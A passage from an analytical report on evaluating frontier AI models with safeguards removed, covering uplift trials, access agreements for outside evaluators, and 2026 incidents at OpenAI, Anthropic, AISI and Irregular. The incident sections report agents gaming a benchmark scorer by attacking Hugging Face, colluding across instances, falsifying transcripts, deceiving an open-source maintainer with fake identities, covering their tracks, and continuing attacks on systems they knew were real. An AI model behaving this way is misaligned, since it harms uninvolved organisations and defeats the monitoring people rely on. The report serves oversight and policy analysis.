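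Bowman and colleagues warn against precise comparisons between the companies. They knew Anthropic's models better, could not read the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and used a Claude model as the judge. The scores also depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting instructions for the auditor. The unflattering results about Opus 4 are probably the hardest to attribute to bias, because they came from its own developer.

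The exercise showed that rival companies could relax safeguards for each other without handing over model parameters, and that they would publish some unfavourable results. The companies exchanged findings before publication to catch misunderstandings. The exercise did not measure how capable any of the models would be with all safeguards removed.

### Trials with people

A model that does well on every biology test can still be of little use to someone who asks it the wrong questions, so uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't.

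Tests of unrestricted models have affected release decisions for some time. For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran trials on planning to acquire biological weapons, along with expert red-teaming and automated tests. It could not rule out that the model would give a dangerous level of help and released it under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Because failing to rule out the danger was enough, even an imprecise trial could justify more protection.

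The trials for Mythos 5 were small. In one, seven chemists with doctorates used the helpful-only snapshot and three had only the internet. Outside experts graded their work. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant uplift over the control group, but with three people in that group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the estimate a lot. Another trial had five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models.

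Participants and expert testers also reported that the helpful-only model gave numbers with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. The only way to tell was to work the numbers out again. This problem would matter more to a novice than to a chemist.

The strongest evidence about novel weapons came from a harmless exercise with the final Mythos 5. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in language models and given 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams did better than all the specialist teams, which Anthropic took to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if the six teams had been ranked at random, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five. No team worked without the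 model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the model.

All of these exercises judged plans on paper. Hong and colleagues tested practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which they describe as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Earlier laboratory trials had ten or fewer participants or were short. Hong and colleagues published their plan in advance, fixed the statistical analysis before learning who was in which group, and had independent judges assess the work.

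In the trial of 153 participants, 4 of the 77 who could use language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, as did 5 of the 76 who could not (6.6 percent).

So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better, and 6 points would nearly double the rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. It is still evidence against very large effects, because the difference would have been clear if the models had enabled a third of the novices to finish.

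It is unclear whether the participants' models had safeguards, and the result's implications for jailbreaks depend on this. If they did, a refusal at an important step could have cancelled out the help with other steps. The trial would then show what a novice gains from a commercial product, and a jailbroken model might help more. If the models had no safeguards, the more likely explanation is that novices lacked manual skill and practice, which a jailbreak would not give them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording every refusal or by giving a third group a helpful-only model.

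The low completion rate and Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 can both be true, because the trial tested novices doing laboratory work with models from mid-2025, while Anthropic's experts judged how a stronger model from 2026 would help professionals who already had laboratory skills. OpenAI treats wet-lab trials as a possible correction to its written tests and says further trials could change its decision to treat Astra as High in biology.

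### What outsiders could check

The table sets out which of the main findings depended on removing safeguards, and how far anyone outside the developer could check them.

| Finding | Were safeguards off? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers | Yes, in the expert sessions and uplift trials | Deloitte's panel broadly agreed; the decision about the threshold was Anthropic's |
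| Astra is below Critical in biology | Partly; the ordinary version did about as well as the helpful-only one | SecureBio ran its own tests, but three of OpenAI's four use unpublished data |
| Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | The final safeguards are meant to block such work | Irregular confirmed a large improvement, but no attack on a fully hardened target |
| Astra makes unrequested attacks in simulations | Classifiers off | A government body designed and ran the test |
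| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests in 2025 | Some filters relaxed | A rival company ran the test on public models |
| Novices gained no clear benefit in the laboratory | Uncertain | Hong and colleagues registered their plan and used independent judges |

Some of these checks have limited independence. The SecureBio and Irregular results reported here come from OpenAI's summaries in its own card. OpenAI also reviews and approves what its contracted testers publish, and says it does so to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. In excerpts from its contracts, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything testers discover by using them.

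Developers' warnings about their own models deserve more trust than their reassurances. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Critical finding for Astra led the companies to restrict their own products. They had little reason to do so without evidence, although a reputation for powerful models may attract customers. The findings that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons and that Astra is not Critical in biology are more convenient for the developers, and depend on thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI has not published its data, which keeps the answers out of models' training material but also prevents most outsiders from repeating the tests. AISI or CAISI, its American counterpart, could repeat them confidentially if OpenAI shared the data and the helpful-only model.

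## Cases in which tests or restricted access went wrong

In 2026, models being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of real organisations several times, and unauthorised people gained access to a model that Anthropic had released only to a few companies. These cases bear on whether it is safe to give outsiders access, though the largest break-in began at a developer, with no outside tester involved.

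### OpenAI's tests and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the benchmark's 898 tasks, an AI agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. The agents ran on two models, neither of which was helpful-only. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such work. The agents also ran without the system prompts that OpenAI uses in its products and without "auto-review", in which another model checks risky actions before an agent takes them.

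OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but the isolation was insufficient. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

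Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on outside services to store material for the attack. Separately, agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

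Impossible tasks seem to have led to this. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them, and they attacked a real company to get around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI never implemented one. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

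OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In late June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. It made repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own tests until July 20, while investigating a separate alert.

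OpenAI then withdrew ExploitGym, stopped all training and use of the research model, and reduced its test environments' network access. It is extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, so the monitor might do worse on a new kind of misconduct.

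Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Their scope excluded OpenAI's response to the incident and the earlier misconduct during training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They themselves needed a model with fewer safeguards, because GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers interfered with their analysis of the attack until OpenAI let them use the model without the classifiers. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them about some of what it read.

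Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the two accounts differ in places. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in the scorer than in the answers. They also estimate that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This disagreement matters for any test that relies on transcripts to detect cheating or sandbagging.

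### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. These runs made up three incidents, involving three models and three victims.

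All the models were trying to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. But the test environment, which belonged to the contractor Irregular, was misconfigured and connected to the internet. Anthropic had not applied the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, though the models still had their safety training and were not helpful-only.

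The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target in the exercise shared its name with a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning but did not stop the attack. In two of them, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

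In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after later concluding that the target was real.

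Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. The first two victims it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and check contractors' environments more rigorously, and it began discussing an independent review with METR.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false instructions support that view, because a model that believes it is in an exercise is doing what it was told when it attacks. They explain Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because it continued after recognising that its target was a real company. Anthropic also notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

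The first review missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed other organisations' systems in January, but the company did not discover this until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The victims of a test can therefore go unwarned for more than half a year, even when the developer has a record of what its model did.

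### AISI's 122 runs

In AISI's July 2026 tests, unlike the others, staff had connected the agents to the internet on purpose. The staff were comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

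In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

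AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

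As at OpenAI, apparently impossible tasks contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, errors in AISI's instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

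AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

### Other incidents at Irregular

OpenAI's models also reached the internet from another misconfigured test at Irregular. The contractor told OpenAI about this on July 29. OpenAI reports that its models, like Anthropic's, had been instructed to find hidden information in a simulation and told they had no internet access. The incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

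Meta disclosed a similar case in August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access and that the model exploited a security flaw in a third-party service. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, describes the statement as very brief and vague. The other details come from unnamed sources. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the victim's internal systems. If that is right, the damage went beyond reading data. The victim has not been publicly identified, and little is known about which safeguards were off.

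Irregular acknowledged that it had unintentionally allowed internet access in a few interactions with its test environments, and that some models had then taken "offensive security actions in the real world" (quoted by CyberScoop). According to ComplexDiscovery, a spokesperson attributed the Meta case to the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. When several developers rely on the same contractor, one mistake can expose all their models.

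### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Unauthorized people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would release the model only to a limited number of companies because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous.

Anthropic has confirmed few details of what happened next. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside contractor's environment, and that it had no evidence the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web.

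Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, which makes the claim of access fairly credible. The claim that the group did not use the model for cybersecurity purposes is weaker, because it comes from the same unnamed person. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when the story broke.

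None of these reports indicates that the group used a version of Mythos Preview with its refusals or filters removed. Anthropic limited who could use the model, but a model with restricted access can still have safeguards. The reports also don't suggest that anyone copied the parameters, so Anthropic could presumably still cut off the group's access. But the same weakness in a contractor's environment could expose a helpful-only model, with worse consequences.

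### The causes, and the part played by outsiders

The table separates four possible causes and adds what role, if any, people outside the developer played.

| Case | Missing safeguards | Isolation | The model's own conduct | Control of credentials | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Classifiers, product system prompts and auto-review | Insufficient | Agents knew the attack was outside their task | Agents used credentials that people had exposed online | None in running the tests |
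| Anthropic at Irregular, July disclosure | Classifiers and monitoring | Misconfigured | One model stopped, one continued, one talked itself out of its doubts | Some victims had weak passwords | Irregular provided the environment |
| OpenAI and Meta at Irregular | Few details public | Misconfigured | Few details public | Few details public | Irregular provided the environment |
| AISI | Cyber classifiers | Internet access on by choice | Agents deceived people without being told to | No known role | AISI is itself an outside tester |
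| Claude Mythos Preview | None known | Not at issue | Not at issue | Reportedly the central problem | Access came through a contractor |

Safeguards would probably have prevented much of the damage. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says its safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues also think classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not investigate this. But testers can't leave these safeguards on when they measure hacking ability, so they have to rely on isolation and monitoring.

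System prompts may keep a model within bounds without making it worse at its intended task. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the software and system prompt of its coding product could reduce the models' tendency to attack forbidden systems by more than 99 percent. In AISI's simulated tests of Astra, clearer instructions against using the internet nearly eliminated the attacks. However, ExploitGym's instructions already told agents to use only the intended flaw, and many looked for ways around this, so instructions can't replace isolation.

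Training contributed to the models' conduct. OpenAI's review of one training run behind the research model found that the model probed systems outside its tasks increasingly often as training went on. Training sometimes rewarded this probing because it produced the right result. Refusal training did not prevent it, perhaps because nobody had asked the model to do harm. Since neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models were helpful-only, these cases can't show whether removing refusals would have made the models' conduct worse.

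These cases give little reason to think that outside testers are the main danger. OpenAI itself ran the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and it missed warnings for weeks. In the cases at Irregular, the outside tester's environment was at fault, but Anthropic attributes its own incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular and accepts that either company could have caught the problem. A developer could make the same mistake in its own environment.

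AISI is the clearest example of an outsider whose test went wrong. It had privileged access to models with their classifiers off and chose to connect them to the internet. AISI says such settings have been common in tests of the most capable models, so a developer might well have got the same result. AISI detected the problem within three days, while Anthropic took months to find some of its own incidents, but the comparison is rough because AISI's agents happened to produce traffic that its security systems recognised.

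Only the Mythos Preview leak clearly depended on giving access to someone outside the developer. According to the press reports, that person worked for a contractor, and nothing suggests that the work was safety testing. No outside evaluator deliberately misused a model or passed it on in any of these cases. The leak is a reason to control contractors' accounts strictly, but it is weak evidence about how trustworthy evaluators are.

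### Why the cases do not give a rate

These reports do not give a reliable probability that a test without safeguards will cause harm. Anthropic's first review found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12. The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, even though Mythos 5 was involved in both.

The two figures measure different things. AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard challenge. Anthropic counted runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and many of those models may never have tried to. The AISI runs were also not independent, because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. The attack on Hugging Face raises the same problem on a larger scale, since it can be counted as one incident or as about 700 failures among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

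For most testing, the total number of runs is unknown. Organisations have little reason to announce a test in which nothing happened. They also find incidents only when they look for them, and the cluster of disclosures in July and August 2026 partly reflects the searches that followed OpenAI's announcement. Irregular did not give a total even for its failures. The Record notes that the contractor wrote of "several" and "a handful" of cases.

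For the same reason, we can't tell from the reports how unusual the Hugging Face attack was. OpenAI calls it an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". Impossible tasks, persistent models and imperfect isolation have each appeared in other tests, which is a reason to doubt that the attack was an outlier. But nobody has published how often they occur together.

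Better investigations would help to explain individual cases. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, under what conditions the incident happened, and whether training had reinforced the misconduct. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. A duty to disclose incidents would have to cover uneventful tests too before anyone could calculate an incident rate. Developers and contractors would have to report how many runs they had made with each set of safeguards, how many they had reviewed, and how often their reviews missed misconduct they had planted as a check.

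## Access by agreement: officials, contracted evaluators and vetted users

Outside experts tested GPT-4 in 2022 and early 2023, before its public release, and OpenAI has continued to give outsiders early versions of its models. Access is still by invitation, and the developer decides who receives a model, which version they get, how long they have it and what they may publish. The terms vary widely, and the testers who receive models without safeguards are often not the ones who learn most about how the company trained the models.

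### Government institutes

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing, renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

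The same announcement confirms that developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have "reduced or removed safeguards", so that CAISI can thoroughly test abilities relevant to national security. It doesn't say which developers do this, or whether they send helpful-only models or ordinary ones with the filters off. The 40 evaluations are therefore not a count of tests on unrestricted models.

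Staff from across government can join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Government testers may therefore have secret information about hostile states' abilities that private testers lack. But the public will probably never see the results of a classified test.

CAISI also tests finished products, which it needs to do with the safeguards on. In July 2025 it looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time, so a shorter test might have reached the wrong conclusion.

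The UK's AISI has a similar voluntary agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, that it had given both governments' institutes early checkpoints of o3 as well as the release candidates. Both institutes have also seen more of the safeguards than customers can. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of their classifiers, the classifiers' scores, and information about the design and known weaknesses.

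After its own incident in July 2026, when agents with their cyber classifiers off acted against real people and organisations, AISI still had access to such models. In December it published results for OpenAI models that lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. AISI had spent five months building the test, a simulated company network, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI said the results are a lower bound on what the models can do.

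A tester who can get a model without safeguards may still be unable to check the safeguards themselves. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, and that its own campaign with outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. But *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) points out that AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration. AISI could estimate one part of misuse risk, how much help the model would give if its safeguards failed, but the public had to rely on OpenAI for the other part, how often the released safeguards would fail.

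### Evaluators under contract

Private evaluators usually work under a confidentiality agreement. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had API access to the final model and to a version described as "railfree", apparently one without guardrails. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, which customers can't. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account before publication.

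Earlier in the year, between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given METR similar access to test their most capable internal models, again with the raw reasoning. METR was assessing the danger from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers still can't see what was removed, but they have METR's judgment of whether it mattered.

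OpenAI confirmed in August 2026 that some outside evaluators test hacking ability using custom configurations with lowered safeguards. It stressed that these tests measure underlying capability, not how its public products behave.

These arrangements are hard to compare because companies describe them in different words. Charnock and colleagues offer a common vocabulary. They separate access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing, then combine the three into access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

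| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs only, but from helpful-only versions and training checkpoints as well; raw reasoning; classifiers on or off | Outline of the training data; system prompt; the company's assertions about its own tests; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
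| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; the probability of each output token; the classifiers' responses | Non-public settings for tools; detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full view and control of internal states; fine-tuning towards any goal the tester sets; direct access to the classifiers | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

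Although helpful-only models are very dangerous to misuse, they belong to the lowest level because the levels mostly reflect how much a tester could learn about the company's technology. Testers can learn little from a helpful-only model's answers about how the company built it, while token probabilities can help them reconstruct parts of its design.

AL1's serious limitation is that testers can't fine-tune the model to recover suppressed knowledge or counter sandbagging. If a helpful-only model fails a task at AL1, that is therefore weaker evidence that it can't do the task than the same failure after fine-tuning at AL2.

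More access of one kind can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, token probabilities save time because they give more precise results from fewer samples. But a tester with three days can't make much use of a thousand pages of documentation, and a tester could detect some hidden behaviours from the model's internal states but not from documentation, however extensive.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal protections can probably deal with those that remain. They found no case in which a company had given outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model, or more than 20 business days. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. The survey dates from January 2026 and relied on public information, so companies may have given more access or time since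 then or in private.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how companies that sign it can meet their obligations under the AI Act. The Code requires them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms, but it refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels to match these.

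Under the Code's Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release, signatories should give outside evaluators the versions of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, along with the model's reasoning. A helpful-only version, if the company has one, would normally qualify. Charnock and colleagues infer that companies probably have to offer the same versions for a full risk assessment before release, since the security risks and costs are likely to be similar. Their reading is reasonable, but they acknowledge that people may disagree about what access the Code requires.

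Apollo Research wants a higher standard. It notes that, under the Code, adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes the model's reasoning and, where appropriate, its internal activations. It thinks outside evaluators should get whatever the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. At a minimum, it asks for access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, activations and models with reduced mitigations. It also wants companies to share any methods they have found for making a model less aware of being tested.

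Equal access would be easier to enforce than a fixed list, because it would keep up with the company's own methods. But a company with poor internal testing would owe outsiders very little access. Apollo Research's minimum list would cover that case.

### Evaluators inside the company

After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI said outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

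OpenAI had already tried a form of embedded evaluation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at the company to examine its monitoring of AI agents. This was separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building, according to a report published by the broadcaster CNA.

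The restrictions on publication were tighter than those on access. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so readers lacked the assurance that METR had been able to give in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The researchers had also not verified OpenAI's claim that it had since fixed the flaws they found in its deployed safeguards. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

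On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it called the first phase of embedded evaluation. OpenAI linked the agreements to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had promised independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

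Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. Under its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They would examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property, but not just because it is unfavourable. The team can speak only to employees OpenAI has chosen, though it may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also ask the team to remove confidential evidence from its two public reports. Apollo Research may explain how the removals affect its conclusions,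 which is an improvement on the summer pilot.

Under a further rule quoted by thezvi, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team may say so. If an employee describes a safety problem that left no written trace, the public might therefore learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

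The other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. Transluce, a lab that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. Goodfire, which develops methods for studying what happens inside a model, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work.

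### How close this comes to an employee's access

In October, METR proposed that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The November agreements fall short of that standard because evaluators need OpenAI's permission to talk to particular employees and leave after six weeks, restrictions that employees don't normally face. thezvi adds that the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

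Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but people closer to the work agree with it on this point. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, recalled watching outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He wrote that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

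OpenAI says its procedures balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the independence of assessments, and that the field has not yet agreed on standards for embedded work. CNA, citing Reuters, reports that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. These are good reasons to supervise devices and have some control over what evaluators publish, but less convincing reasons for OpenAI to choose which employees an evaluator may question. Evaluators already see source code and training data under confidentiality terms, and an employee's candid view of a safety test is unlikely to be worth more to a competitor than the code.

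By early December, the dispute had moved to whether OpenAI was providing even what it had announced. Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company intended to give, and that he was disappointed Meinke had spoken out during negotiations. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes a memo in which Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo Research had agreed to examine.

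According to Elbadil's Arabic-language report *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an OpenAI employee described the same material differently, as the complete training record of a new frontier model. The two sides disagree about how much of the training Apollo Research can see, but both are describing a single model.

Even a complete training record would cover only part of the assessment. It could show whether training rewarded subversion, and perhaps whether the model's reasoning would have revealed it, but not what other models did during internal use. OpenAI's word "initial" may be a fair answer to this, because the assessment has two stages and Apollo Research could receive more in the second. However, OpenAI had announced access to "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural, for the first stage alone. The talks were still continuing in early December,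 so the final terms may be better.

These agreements may be less useful for predicting what a jailbroken model would do than their scale suggests. They focus on whether models are aligned and whether monitoring works, not on how much a model could help a criminal. OpenAI has described access to public models, unreleased models and checkpoints, without specifically mentioning helpful-only versions. An early checkpoint may refuse less than the finished model, but it hasn't been trained to comply with everything. CAISI, which works under a much older kind of agreement, may be better placed to measure dangerous capabilities.

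### Vetted customers

Some customers can use models with fewer safeguards for their own work. OpenAI offers this through Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic through its Cyber Verification Program. Both serve security professionals, whose legitimate work a classifier can flag as an attack. For example, a consultant who tests a client's network for weaknesses asks a model for much the same help as an intruder would. Anthropic also requires organisations to apply for access to its Mythos models.

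Relaxing a classifier for a vetted customer leaves the model's refusal training in place, so when the model declines to build something, the customer learns little about whether it could. Vetted customers are better placed to notice where classifiers interfere with legitimate work, which tests of dangerous capabilities don't measure.

Vetting also gives the developer less control than an evaluation contract does. A contract can specify the tasks and who will carry them out, whereas a vetted customer brings its own tasks and may have many employees and contractors. The Mythos Preview leak reportedly happened through the access of someone who worked for a contractor, which checks on the organisations that received the model would not have caught.

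### The developers' own staff

A developer's employees can get unrestricted models without applying to an outside body. Leading developers widely use helpful-only versions for internal tests. OpenAI's own staff ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and ran them without classifiers and other product protections. Their employer decides which employees may use such models and what they may ask.

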